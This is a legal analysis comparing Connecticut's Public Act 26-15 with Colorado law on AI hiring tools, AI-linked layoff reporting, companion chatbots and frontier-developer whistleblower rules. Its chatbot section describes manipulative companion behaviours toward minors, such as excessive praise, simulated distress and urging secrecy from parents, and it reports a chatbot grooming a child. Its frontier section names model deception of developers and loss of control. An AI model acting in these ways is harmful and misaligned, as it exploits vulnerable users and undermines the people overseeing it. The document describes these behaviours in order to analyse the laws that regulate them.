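A developer that marketed, configured, sold or licensed a tool for employment decisions must give employers all the information they need for these disclosures. If a manager pastes forty résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot's maker probably has no such duty. The employer must still notify the applicants and work out for itself how the chatbot assesses their data.

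Connecticut requires much less of developers than Colorado does. For example, if a vendor knows that its candidate-ranking software misreads foreign nursing degrees, the Act doesn't require it to warn a hospital that uses the software, because the hospital doesn't need that information for its notice.

Employers and developers in Connecticut can withhold trade secrets and other legally protected information, but they must notify the person they are withholding it from and give the basis. Colorado's statute requires only the notification. In Connecticut, if a vendor refuses to tell the hospital how its ranker weighs experience, the vendor must notify the hospital. But the hospital never had that information, so it isn't withholding it from applicants and can arguably send them a vague description without mentioning the vendor's refusal. CBIA says its lobbying helped secure the trade secret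 protections.

A vendor can also take over the employer's disclosure duties through a binding contract that clearly lists which ones. This makes sense when the vendor runs the application website and can add the notice itself. Because the employer's duties apply "except as provided" in the section on these contracts, an employer that has handed them over is probably no longer responsible if the vendor forgets. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, advises its members to review their vendor contracts for disclosure duties, audit rights and indemnities. Unlike Colorado, Connecticut doesn't ban clauses in these contracts that make an employer pay for its vendor's discrimination.

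### A year's delay and three months of leniency

Sections 7 to 12 took effect on 1 October 2026, but the duties to inform and notify apply only to tools deployed on or after 1 October 2027. Violating those duties is an unfair trade practice, for which Connecticut's consumer protection statute allows penalties of up to $5,000 per wilful violation, a quarter of Colorado's maximum.

For violations up to 31 December 2027, Connecticut's attorney general may give a business 60 days to correct the problem before suing. This provision applies for fifteen months, but the notice duties don't take effect until the last three. The attorney general can choose whether to offer the 60 days, whereas Colorado's must usually offer a cure period until 2030.

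It is unclear whether employers that already use a ranker must send notices about it. The Act defines "deploy" as putting a tool "into use". If a tool can be put into use only once, a hospital that switches on its ranker in September 2027, just before the duties start on 1 October, might never owe anyone a notice about it. Law firms describe the start date differently. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) refers to "systems deployed on or after" that date, while Nixon Peabody's *Connecticut's new AI legislation* (2026) says the duties bind employers "using AI" from then.

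Nixon Peabody's wording fits the written notice better. Section 10 applies to an employer that deploys a tool "to generate any output" for a decision about an employee or applicant, which seems to describe something the employer does every time it fills a post. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) also summarises the duties as falling on "those who use" the technology. A permanent exemption for older tools would also reward employers for rushing to buy one.

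Still, the legislature could have avoided the problem by tying the duties to the date of the decision, as Colorado did. Section 9, which covers tools that interact with people, doesn't mention generating an output, so an employer with an old interview chatbot has a better argument for not disclosing it than one with an old ranking tool. The attorney general will effectively choose the initial interpretation by deciding whom to sue.

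### No excuse, but no audit

Since 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination under state law can't use its reliance on an employment decision tool as a defence, regardless of when it acquired the tool. Sections 13 and 14 add this rule to two existing provisions, which together cover race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation and other traits.

Blaming the software was probably never much of a defence, since an employer that lets software choose its staff is still making the decision. CBIA opposed the rule, arguing that it exposes employers to more lawsuits and could discourage small firms from using software designed to reduce bias. But using a tool doesn't count as evidence of discrimination, and an employer can still argue that the tool measured something the job requires. The rule seems more likely to shorten arguments in existing lawsuits than to lead to many new lawsuits.

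The same sections allow a court or the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state agency that hears these complaints, to consider evidence of "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts". They can look at how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and what the employer did about it. An earlier version of the bill apparently went further than allowing them to consider testing. A committee report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes testing as "a defense against discrimination claims".

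The law firm Ogletree Deakins calls such evidence a "mitigating factor", but it can also count against an employer. Suppose a hospital tests its ranker and finds that it shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. If the hospital fixes the ranker and retests it, the results will help in court. If it keeps using the ranker unchanged, the same results may be a rejected woman's best evidence.

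The incentive to test is therefore strongest for employers that expect good results or are willing to act on bad ones. An employer that suspects a problem and doesn't want to pay to fix it may prefer not to test. Others may have their lawyers commission the tests, so that they can try to keep bad results confidential and disclose only good ones. A rejected applicant's lawyer can point out that an employer never tested, but the Act doesn't tell the commission to count this against the employer.

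Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) suggests that employers could instead buy products the developer has tested. Many employers, such as a clinic that hires twelve people a year, will have to because they have too few applicants for a meaningful test of their own. But a ranking tool that treats men and women equally across a developer's thousand customers may not do so for one clinic's applicants, and the Act doesn't require the developer to share its test results. The law firm Paul Hastings expects testing to matter mainly in claims about unequal results, where an employer can use it to show that it tried to limit the disparity or that its criteria were related to the job.

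According to LegiPlex's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections For Employees* (2026), a separate Connecticut bill, Senate Bill 435, would have required human oversight and regular bias audits by independent auditors, and given employees a right to sue. Public Act 26-15 contains none of these. An audit would expose a ranker's bias even if nobody complained, whereas an employer that tests voluntarily can keep the results private. Connecticut did make testing easier in 2025, when it amended its privacy law to let businesses use personal data internally to check for bias.

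### One résumé ranker in Hartford and Denver

Suppose a nurse applies for jobs at two hospitals, one in Hartford and one in Denver, that use the same résumé ranker. The ranker misreads her three years on a cardiac ward as three months and scores her 38 out of 100. Both hospitals reject her on 15 November 2027, and the score is the deciding factor in both decisions.

In Hartford, the applicant receives a written notice before the employer rejects her. The notice names the ranking tool and states that the tool will compare the work history on her résumé with the job's requirements. She could then describe her experience more clearly or apply elsewhere, but she can't insist that a person read her application instead. Connecticut's privacy law lets people opt out of some automated decisions, but according to Marmor and colleagues, that right doesn't apply in employment.

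After the rejection, the Hartford hospital owes her nothing more under the Act. She can write to the address on the notice and ask what went wrong, but nobody has to reply, so she may never find out about the three months. The enacted law doesn't require an explanation after a rejection or give people a right to correct data, though Marmor and colleagues list both among Connecticut's requirements. An earlier draft did let people examine and correct data from third parties, according to the committee report.

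In Denver, the only thing she may notice before the decision is a line on the hospital's careers page disclosing that it uses such software. Her rights under Colorado law begin when the hospital rejects her. The hospital has until 15 December to explain the decision and the ranking software's role in it. She can then correct the error and ask for a human review, but the hospital may have hired someone else by then.

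| | Hartford | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Written notice to her, with six items | Public posting is enough |
| Name of the ranker | Before the decision | After the rejection, if she asks |
| Categories and sources of her data | Before the decision | After the rejection, if she asks |
| Explanation of the rejection | None | By 15 December |
| Correction of the error | No right under the Act | Yes |
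| Human review | No right | If commercially reasonable |
| If the hospital sends her nothing | Attorney general may allow 60 days to fix it | Attorney general must usually allow 60 days |

This nurse's problem is a factual mistake, so she is clearly better off in Denver. The notice in Hartford would help her more if it came early enough for her to fix something the ranker drew on, such as an outdated profile held by a data broker. It also gives every applicant the product's name, so a union or a journalist could find out which Connecticut employers use a ranker with a bad reputation. But if the Hartford hospital installed its ranker before October 2027 and the narrow reading of "deploy" is right, she doesn't get even the notice, whereas in Denver the installation date makes no difference.

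If the ranker had marked her down because she is a woman, neither state's notices would reveal the pattern. She could bring a discrimination claim against either hospital. Colorado's law also expressly allows claims against the vendor. To sue the vendor in Connecticut, she would have to rely on something like the older ban on aiding and abetting discrimination. That ban applies to "any person", but it is uncertain whether selling a biased ranker would count.

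### Reporting layoffs linked to AI

Since 1 October 2026, employers that notify Connecticut of a plant closing or mass layoff under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act must also disclose whether the job cuts are "related" to their own use of AI or to another change in technology. The Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a closing or mass layoff. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN*, a closing generally means shutting a site or unit where 50 or more people lose their jobs. A mass layoff generally means laying off 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of its workforce.

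A "yes" could therefore mean either a chatbot or a new conveyor belt, unless the state's form separates the two. The word "related" is broad and seems to include layoffs in which AI was one of several reasons. But only the employer's own use of AI counts, so a call centre that lays off workers because its biggest client switched to chatbots can truthfully answer "no". The disclosure also doesn't cover smaller layoffs or jobs that employers stop filling.

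Section 26, which creates this duty, has no penalty, and the attorney general's power over hiring notices doesn't extend to it. The labor commissioner is supposed to prescribe the form of the disclosure, but on 27 November the department's online instructions for layoff notices still didn't mention AI. An employer that followed them could easily leave out the disclosure. The commissioner had earlier asked legislators to make sure that the requirement wouldn't add to the department's expenses (Bartolomeo, 2026, *March 4, 2026 General Law Committee, SB 5*).

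No figures on employers' answers in Connecticut had appeared by early December. New York's experience is discouraging. The state began asking employers about AI in 2025, and Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no layoff notice cited it in the following year. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025, and presumably some of those were in New York. Companies may be more willing to credit AI when describing their plans to investors than when filling in a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that a checkbox will reveal little without clear guidance on what counts.

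California will have a somewhat different rule from July 2027. Its law covers layoffs caused by AI or other automation, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). That test is narrower than Connecticut's, but California must also publish a statewide summary every quarter, while Connecticut's Act doesn't require the state to publish anything about the answers it receives.

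Connecticut's first bill would have required the Labor Department to run a research hub to track AI's effects on workers. Bartolomeo told the committee that the department lacked the staff and expertise and would need to hire an economist and an analyst. The Senate dropped the hub and gave the University of Connecticut until 1 January 2027 to study how the state could track AI-related layoffs, what data it should collect, and how AI may affect entry-level jobs. The researchers will have at most three months of employers' answers, but they can recommend that the state improve the question it asks employers.

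## Chatbot rules in both states

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 also regulates chatbots that people use for companionship. Sections 4 to 6 apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act. Both laws require companies to make clear that a chatbot is a machine, respond when someone mentions suicide, and take more care with minors than with adults. Connecticut's law covers fewer chatbots but sets more detailed limits on how they may treat children. Colorado's law requires companies to estimate which of their users are children.

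Governor Polis signed Colorado's bill on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's website gives the date as 1 July, apparently by mistake. The bill divided legislators more than the ADMT Act did, passing the Senate 24 to 11 and the House, on the final vote, 42 to 22.

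### Which chatbots the laws cover

Connecticut's rules apply to an "artificial intelligence companion", which the Connecticut General Assembly defined as AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". What matters is what the chatbot can do, so a general-purpose assistant that draws on earlier conversations may well qualify, even if most people use it for homework. One that keeps nothing from earlier conversations probably doesn't. The definition has seven exclusions:

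- chatbots used only for purposes such as business operations, customer service, patient care in a facility, education or finance, if nobody markets them as companions
- chatbots in video games that can discuss only the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship and are unlikely to cause emotional attachment
- narrow teaching tools tied to a curriculum, without open-ended companionship
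- health tools, such as medication reminders, that don't pose as human, have human-like features or try to meet emotional needs
- tools for one topic or task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health
- companies that supply a model to another business, to the extent that they don't alone decide how it reaches users

The last item oddly excludes a company from the definition of a chatbot, but it is clearly meant to make the maker of a companion app follow the rules when a developer licenses its model to the app.

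Colorado's law has no relationship test and covers any AI system that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation", so a general-purpose chatbot qualifies even if it keeps no memory of its users. The version that the House approved in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), had eleven exclusions, including customer service, business software, video games and theme parks. It also excluded chatbots used by organisations subject to the federal health privacy law. A clinic that gives teenage patients a therapy chatbot to use at home would therefore be exempt in Colorado but probably not in Connecticut.

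A Senate committee widened these exclusions in May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added an exclusion for features inside other software, such as a help assistant in a photo editor, unless the feature belongs to a social media platform or is designed for companionship or emotional dependence. The House had exempted voice assistants only if they were unable to "maintain" a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The committee changed "maintain" to "encourage", so an assistant on a phone could discuss suicide with a teenager and still be exempt.

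The Colorado attorney general's draft rules of 11 August could further narrow the exclusion for features. To decide whether a chatbot is designed for companionship, the Department of Law would consider whether users can give it a name or backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether its makers "failed to address" flattery in its training. Many ordinary assistants have at least one of these features. The draft also counts licensing a chatbot to another company as making it publicly available, so a supplier that Connecticut exempts could be responsible in Colorado.

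### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Each law puts its duties on the "operator", roughly the company that offers the chatbot to users. The table shows when an operator must disclose that its chatbot is AI. The Colorado column follows the House's wording for minors, which the draft rules still refer to.

| | Connecticut | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Only if a reasonable user would think the companion was human | Always |
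| Adults | At the start of the first conversation in 24 hours, then every three hours | At the start of the first conversation each day, then every three hours |
| Minors | At the start of the first conversation in 24 hours, then every hour | At the start of each conversation, then every three hours |
| If a notice is always visible | No other notice needed | No repeated notices needed, but adults still get one at the start of the day |
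| If the user asks | Operator must take reasonable measures to stop the companion claiming to be human | Chatbot must disclose that it is AI |

The Colorado Sun reported in February that legislators were struggling to fit state rules to companies that operate nationally. For chatbots, a company can comply with both laws fairly easily by keeping a notice on the screen. This is also the safest choice in Connecticut, because the hourly duty depends on the user's real age rather than what the operator knows. A company breaks the law if it reminds a 15-year-old only every three hours, even if she claimed to be 19.

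Colorado's draft rules are more detailed. A permanent notice would have to be at least as large as the largest text on the screen, and a spoken notice would have to be louder than the conversation. Opening a new conversation or switching to another character would not restart the three-hour clock, because the draft treats these as one continuous interaction.

A notice helps someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but it is unlikely to help a teenager who has become attached to a chatbot she knows is software. Both laws therefore also regulate what the chatbot may tell her.

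### Responding to signs of suicide

Connecticut requires every companion to have a protocol for users in danger. The protocol must detect messages "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence, and must stop the companion from encouraging any of these. After the first such message, the companion must refer the user to mental health resources, including the 988 crisis line. If the user sends another, it must refer them to mental health services in line with clinical best practice. The operator must publish the protocol on its website, so outside researchers can check whether the companion follows it.

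Because of the word "clearly", an operator could argue that the rule doesn't cover a message from someone who says he has started giving away his belongings, even though this is a well-known warning sign.

Colorado's duty covers any prompt about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but not threats against other people. The chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service, which under the House's wording can't be a law enforcement agency. The operator must also have a procedure for repeated or severe signs. The draft rules leave that procedure to operators but would require them to describe it to the state, including when a human gets involved, when the company calls emergency services, and how it tells real danger from a figure of speech.

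Both laws require "evidence-based methods", but neither defines the phrase. Connecticut requires these methods for detecting risk. Sections 4 to 6 of its law don't authorize anyone to write rules, so a court may have to decide whether a company's own unpublished test counts as evidence. Colorado requires the methods for the figures that operators report to the state. Its draft rules define them as methods that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom a method identifies, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it correctly identifies as such.

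The draft's examples are poorly suited to chatbots. They include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and a question from a standard depression questionnaire, both of which clinicians use by asking patients directly. Chatbot companies usually run software that scans messages that aren't answers to clinical questions. A method that works in a clinic may not work on song lyrics, jokes and fan fiction, so companies would need to validate their own software, and smaller ones may not have enough data to do so.

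### Finding out who is a minor

Connecticut's rules for minors apply if an operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. The law doesn't require age checks. A user who mentions her ninth-grade maths test gives the operator reason to believe she is a minor, but an operator that doesn't look for such clues might never notice them. The law also protects an operator that had reason to believe the user was an adult. It doesn't specify what happens when the evidence conflicts, such as when a user enters a false birth date and then talks about middle school.

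In Colorado, operators must estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods. The duties towards minors then apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor. The draft rules also deal with operators that wilfully disregard "clear and convincing information", such as repeated talk of school or a complaint from a parent. The draft rules would not let an operator rely only on the age a user types in, or treat an inconclusive estimate as proof that someone is an adult.

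This makes it harder for a company to remain ignorant of its users' ages, but it affects everyone's privacy, because an operator has to assess adults as well to identify minors. Privacy and civil liberties groups have long objected to online age checks for this reason. People also tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, and the draft would have operators reassess ages using earlier conversations, behaviour and payment methods. The company would therefore have more evidence about the people who talk to its chatbot most intimately.

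The Colorado Department of Law tried to limit the harm in its draft. Operators could collect only the data they need to estimate age, could use it for nothing else unless the law required it, and should delete it as soon as possible. They couldn't make a government ID the only way to prove age. The draft would accept cryptographic proofs that show only whether someone is a minor, and it would require operators to use age signals that phones and app stores send under other laws. These signals are probably the least intrusive option, since a parent can enter a child's age once when setting up a phone.

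Another part of the draft works against these limits by requiring operators to report how many users fall into each of several age groups, including 18 to 24 and "over twenty-five". To do this, a company would have to estimate adults' ages more precisely than it would just to separate them from minors, which is the only distinction the law needs. The draft also has no group for people who are exactly 25.

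### Sexual content and emotional dependence

Under Connecticut's law, an operator may not offer a companion to someone it has reason to believe is a minor unless it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent harmful behaviour. The companion must not have romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the minor. It must not encourage self-harm, violence, disordered eating or illegal drinking or drug use, or discourage the minor from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult. The reference to industry standards is the weakness, because if most companion apps let their characters flirt with teenagers, a company could argue that its own poor filter meets the standard.

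The law also requires measures against any manipulative technique that is meant to prolong a minor's use of the companion. It lists eight:

- prompting or reminding the minor to use the companion for emotional support or company
- praising the minor excessively
- imitating a romantic relationship or building a romantic bond
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete the account
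- trying to isolate the minor from family or friends, to make the minor rely only on the companion for emotional support, or to create similar dependence
- encouraging the minor to keep information from a parent, guardian or other trusted adult
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor should return often
- asking for a gift or purchase by indicating that the relationship depends on it

Operators must also prevent the companion from being optimised for engagement in ways that disregard any of these rules. The list is specific enough that a researcher could test a companion by posing as a fourteen-year-old, typing that she is going to bed, and seeing whether it begs her to stay. Intent is harder to prove, because a model can learn to flatter people when users rate flattery highly, even if nobody at the company planned it. The operator could argue that the praise wasn't intended to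 keep anyone talking.

Colorado's rules on dependence are more general. Operators must take measures to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with a minor. The House's wording lists claiming to be human or sentient, romantic innuendo, and playing an adult in a romance with a minor as examples. Operators also can't give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, to increase use. Representative Javier Mabrey, one of the bill's sponsors, told Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported it, that the state would not tolerate "the gamification of childhood". The draft rules would count login streaks and leaderboards as rewards. That may go further than the statute, because a streak that earns a reward every seventh day is predictable.

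The House rejected two attempts to make the bill more specific. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026) would have banned "grooming behavior", meaning a pattern of building a minor's trust to increase dependence, for example by encouraging secrecy or escalating intimacy. The Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2026), which failed 23 to 40, would have banned chatbots from encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults, as Connecticut's law does.

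The attorney general's draft brought much of this back. The department would consider, when judging whether an operator's measures were reasonable, whether the operator had tested for chatbots that encourage secrecy, urge a child to withdraw from her parents, or express loneliness or guilt to keep her talking. An operator could object that the attorney general is imposing by rule what the House voted down. The department's best answer is that these are factors to weigh and not separate bans, and that a child who keeps secrets from every adult is isolated from "real-world supports", which the statute does mention.

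The rules on sexual content caused a dispute in Colorado. The bill originally required "reasonable measures" against such content, and the House changed this to "technically feasible measures". A mother whose daughter died by suicide after a chatbot sexually groomed her renewed her calls for a veto when the bill passed the Senate, according to a Denver Post report in the Miami Herald. The enacted law covers explicit sexual conduct and intimate digital depictions, and requires a protocol for the chatbot to stop engaging when a user raises sexual conduct with a minor.

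"Technically feasible" could be a weaker or stricter standard than "reasonable". It could be weaker because a company might argue that no filter catches everything, so a failure doesn't show that it could have done better. It could be stricter because it leaves out cost, which a test of reasonableness would normally include. The draft rules are strict. Under them, one factor would be whether the company could have used another safeguard, "including substantially altering" the chatbot "or choosing not to deploy" it. Since a company can always choose not to release a product, nearly everything would count as feasible under this factor, and operators have good reason to oppose it.

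### Parents' controls and claims to be a therapist

Both states require controls for minors and their parents. Connecticut's must cover screen time and account settings. Colorado's must cover privacy and account settings, and the House's wording lets minors decide whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations and whether the company trains on their data. The draft rules would turn memory and training off by default, which protects privacy and should also make it harder for a chatbot to build a relationship over months. The draft doesn't specify which setting applies if a minor turns memory on and a parent turns it off.

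Connecticut bars companions from offering mental health services to minors unless they are designed for that purpose and meet several conditions. Developers must follow clinical best practice and establish who is accountable for harm. The minor and any therapist treating them must be able to find out how the companion works and what happens to the minor's data. The companion must display a notice at the start of each conversation that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody may market it as a substitute for one. Sections 4 to 6 have no such rule for adults.

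Colorado protects adults too, but only against false claims. An operator can't state that a chatbot's answers come from a licensed health, legal or mental health professional or a dietitian, or that they are equivalent to such a professional's services. The introduced bill also banned implying this, but the enacted one doesn't. The draft rules move back towards the introduced bill by making it relevant whether the operator prevents users from creating characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" that could mislead a reasonable person. An operator doesn't break the ban on false claims if its chatbot gives bad legal advice without claiming to be a lawyer.

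### Colorado's annual report

Only Colorado requires operators to report to the state. From July 2027, they must tell the attorney general each year how often their chatbots referred someone to a crisis service and what protocols they use. The attorney general must publish data from the reports. The statute also lets the attorney general ask for further measures of whether the safeguards work, and the office gave this as its main reason for writing chatbot rules.

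The August draft would also require operators to report the total number of conversations, the share of referrals that involved real risk, how many minors they had mistaken for adults, and how long they took to handle complaints about sexual content. Companies with fewer than 500,000 monthly users would have to report as well, though any company could reuse a similar report written for another state and add what was missing.

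The share of referrals that involved real risk could easily mislead. If 100 of 100,000 conversations involve someone in danger, and a company's software identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its 1,089 referrals would reach a person at risk. That figure would make the software look bad, although it missed just ten people and a needless referral does little harm. A company could improve the figure by making its software less sensitive, but the software would then miss more people. Under the draft, operators would explain how they measure missed cases but could choose the measure, so readers may be unable to compare companies on missed cases, which matter most.

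The dates also need correcting. The draft requires the first report by 1 July 2027 but has it cover all of 2027, even though the year will be only half over. The House's wording, "preceding calendar year", would make the report cover 2026, before the duties began.

### Who can enforce the rules

Each state's attorney general enforces its chatbot rules. Connecticut treats violations as unfair trade practices, with the same penalties as for its hiring rules but without the 60-day cure period. Section 5 expressly rules out private lawsuits over the general duties on notices and suicide, but section 6, on minors, has no such sentence. A parent's lawyer could argue that the legislature left it out to allow private lawsuits over the rules on minors, but the argument will probably fail because section 6 still makes the attorney general the only enforcer.

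Colorado's bill originally set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The House raised it to $5,000 and made each unlawful output a separate violation, so 200 sexual messages to one child could have led to $1 million in penalties. Senators later amended the bill, so the final figure may differ. Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026) forecast no revenue from the law in its first two budget years. It also forecast no extra spending, because the attorney general's office is supposed to collect, review and publish the reports with its existing budget.

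The pause in xAI's case may also delay enforcement of Colorado's chatbot rules. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) places the Chatbot Safety Act in the same part of the state code as the 2024 Act, and the House's bill added its definitions to the 2024 Act's first section. On a literal reading, the attorney general can't act on chatbot violations in the first weeks of 2027 either.

Families can still bring ordinary claims, such as for negligence or a defective product. The parents who protested in May feared that the bill would make these claims harder to win. Their fear had some basis, because Colorado's product liability statute presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with the state's standards when the maker sold it. A company that had followed the new rules would invoke this presumption, though a jury can reject it and a court might decide that a chatbot isn't a product.

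### Do the rules restrict free speech?

xAI's objections to the 2024 Act fit the chatbot rules better, because these rules regulate what a chatbot may tell people. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a rule against romance or excessive praise restricts that speech because of its content, and a court would normally apply strict scrutiny. Minors also have free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

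The states would first reply that a chatbot's output may not be speech at all. In a May 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the company Character.AI as protected speech at that early stage. No higher court has settled the question. The states could also argue that they are regulating a product's design. Begging a child not to log off is a way to keep a customer, and the law has never protected every sales technique just because it uses words. The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* reports that one argument for the bill in the House was that chatbots, unlike real people, have no legal duty to consider anyone's well-being.

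Some provisions are much safer from constitutional challenge than others. A notice that a chatbot is AI states a plain fact, and the Supreme Court has let states keep sexual material from minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). Connecticut's ban on all romantic interaction is more exposed because it could stop a seventeen-year-old from writing a love scene with a chatbot's help, even if the scene were no more obscene than *Romeo and Juliet*. The restriction on "excessively praising" a minor is also exposed because the phrase is vague, although it applies only to praise intended to keep the minor talking.

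Colorado's age estimation rule could face a separate challenge because it affects adults' access to lawful speech. NetChoice has sued many states over age checks on social media and has often won. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages. Colorado can rely on that ruling for sexual chatbots, but most chatbots cover many subjects and are not mainly sexual. The state's better argument is that the statute lets operators use a signal from the user's phone instead of asking every adult for identification.

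The Colorado legislature also wrote that nothing in the act authorises "content moderation practices inconsistent with the United States constitution". This clause changes little, because no state can authorise such practices anyway, but it may encourage a judge to read a doubtful provision narrowly instead of striking it down.

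## Connecticut's rules for frontier developers, AI-made content and subscriptions

Public Act 26-15 also lightly regulates the companies that build the most capable AI models. It protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks but does not require any company to test its models or publish a safety plan. Its rules for consumer products are more demanding. Since 1 October 2026, large providers of image, audio and video generators have had to mark the content their systems generate, and companies that sell AI subscriptions have had to disclose how they may limit the service.

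### Which companies and risks count

Section 2 applies to frontier developers, meaning businesses operating in Connecticut that train, or intend to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that many. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the last calendar year.

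The count includes fine-tuning as well as the original training. Vahid Behzadan of the Connecticut AI Alliance, a consortium that includes 21 colleges, worried that the definition might cover universities and small start-ups, according to a Connecticut General Assembly committee report. A university that adapts a company's model is probably not covered, because the Act seems to count only the computing the university itself uses.

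A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

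The advocacy group Connecticut Voices for Children told legislators that this threshold was extremely high, and asked for additional tiers of risk modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The condition about oversight may exclude even more than the numerical thresholds do. If criminals direct a model at every step of an attack on a water company, the attack may not count, however many people it harms. A collapse in share prices doesn't count, because Connecticut's Act leaves equity out of its definition of property.

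The law firm Hunton (2026) notes that California sets its computing threshold in the definition of a frontier model, whereas Connecticut sets it in the definition of a developer. As a result, Connecticut's Act defines catastrophic risk as harm from a "frontier model" but never defines that term, so a company could argue that its smaller models fall outside the section.

### Who can speak up

The main protection is for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address at least one of these risks:

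- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses), or tampering with them, that causes death, injury or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer that undermines control or monitoring, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

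A salesperson who comes across an alarming test result isn't a covered employee. Connecticut's older whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected crime or other violation to a public body, and section 2 bans company policies that would penalise her for reporting. But a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law, so a covered employee's report is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activity poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

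Section 2 may not cover all retaliation. It forbids a developer to adopt or enforce a rule, policy or contract under which a manager may retaliate, but it doesn't directly forbid the retaliation. A company that dismissed a safety researcher without citing any policy could argue that it hadn't enforced one. Hunton nonetheless describes the section as banning retaliation, which is surely what legislators intended.

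Written contracts are easier to police. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, advises developers to check their employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements for terms that could be read as allowing penalties. A clause that cancels an employee's shares if she reports a danger would be an obvious example.

It is also unclear whether the protection covers employees outside Connecticut. The definition of a covered employee has no requirement about where the person works, so it could include a researcher in San Francisco whose employer sells chatbots in Hartford. The employer would probably argue that Connecticut has no authority to regulate employment contracts in California.

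### The anonymous channel

By 1 January 2027, each large frontier developer must have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. The developer must give the employee "reasonable updates" on any investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and updates with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

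Quarterly reports make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them. But the Act has no faster route for urgent reports, so a concern about a model due for release next week could take up to three months to reach them. Anonymity may also offer little protection, because a report about one obscure test might narrow the possible sources to a team of four people.

The enacted text does not require developers to investigate reports or act immediately to remove dangers, although Marmor and colleagues say developers must do both. A company could apparently comply by reading a report, deciding to do nothing, telling the employee so and informing its directors.

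All frontier developers, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either post a notice at work and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or send everyone a written notice each year and collect acknowledgments.

### Does a $1,000 penalty deter anyone?

A developer that breaks these rules owes the state at most $1,000 per violation. The smallest company that counts as large earns that much in about a minute. A business that wilfully leaves out the terms of an AI subscription can owe five times as much, because the omission is an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer statute. The Act has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted an unlawful policy once for each of 300 covered employees, the developer could owe $300,000.

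The penalty alone therefore deters almost nobody, and an injunction is the more serious threat. The attorney general can ask the Superior Court in Hartford to make a company drop a policy or open a reporting channel, and the court's power to grant "equitable relief" might extend to giving a dismissed researcher her job back. The company must obey the order while it appeals, so it couldn't keep her out during a two-year appeal. If it loses, it must also pay for the state's investigation, expert witnesses and lawyers, which could easily cost more than the penalty.

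But the attorney general has to learn of a violation first, and the internal reports don't go to the state. In practice, an employee who has already suffered for speaking up would have to tell the attorney general about it.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use similar definitions but require much more of developers. Connecticut's law does not require published governance frameworks, transparency reports or a system for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A framework explains how a company looks for catastrophic risks and responds to them. Transparency reports give the public information about particular models.

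The biggest omission from Connecticut's law is probably a requirement to report incidents. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, the developer generally has 15 days to notify officials in California and 72 hours in New York. Connecticut officials would learn of it only if someone chose to tell them. California's penalties for breaking its publication and reporting rules are also much larger than Connecticut's, at up to $1 million.

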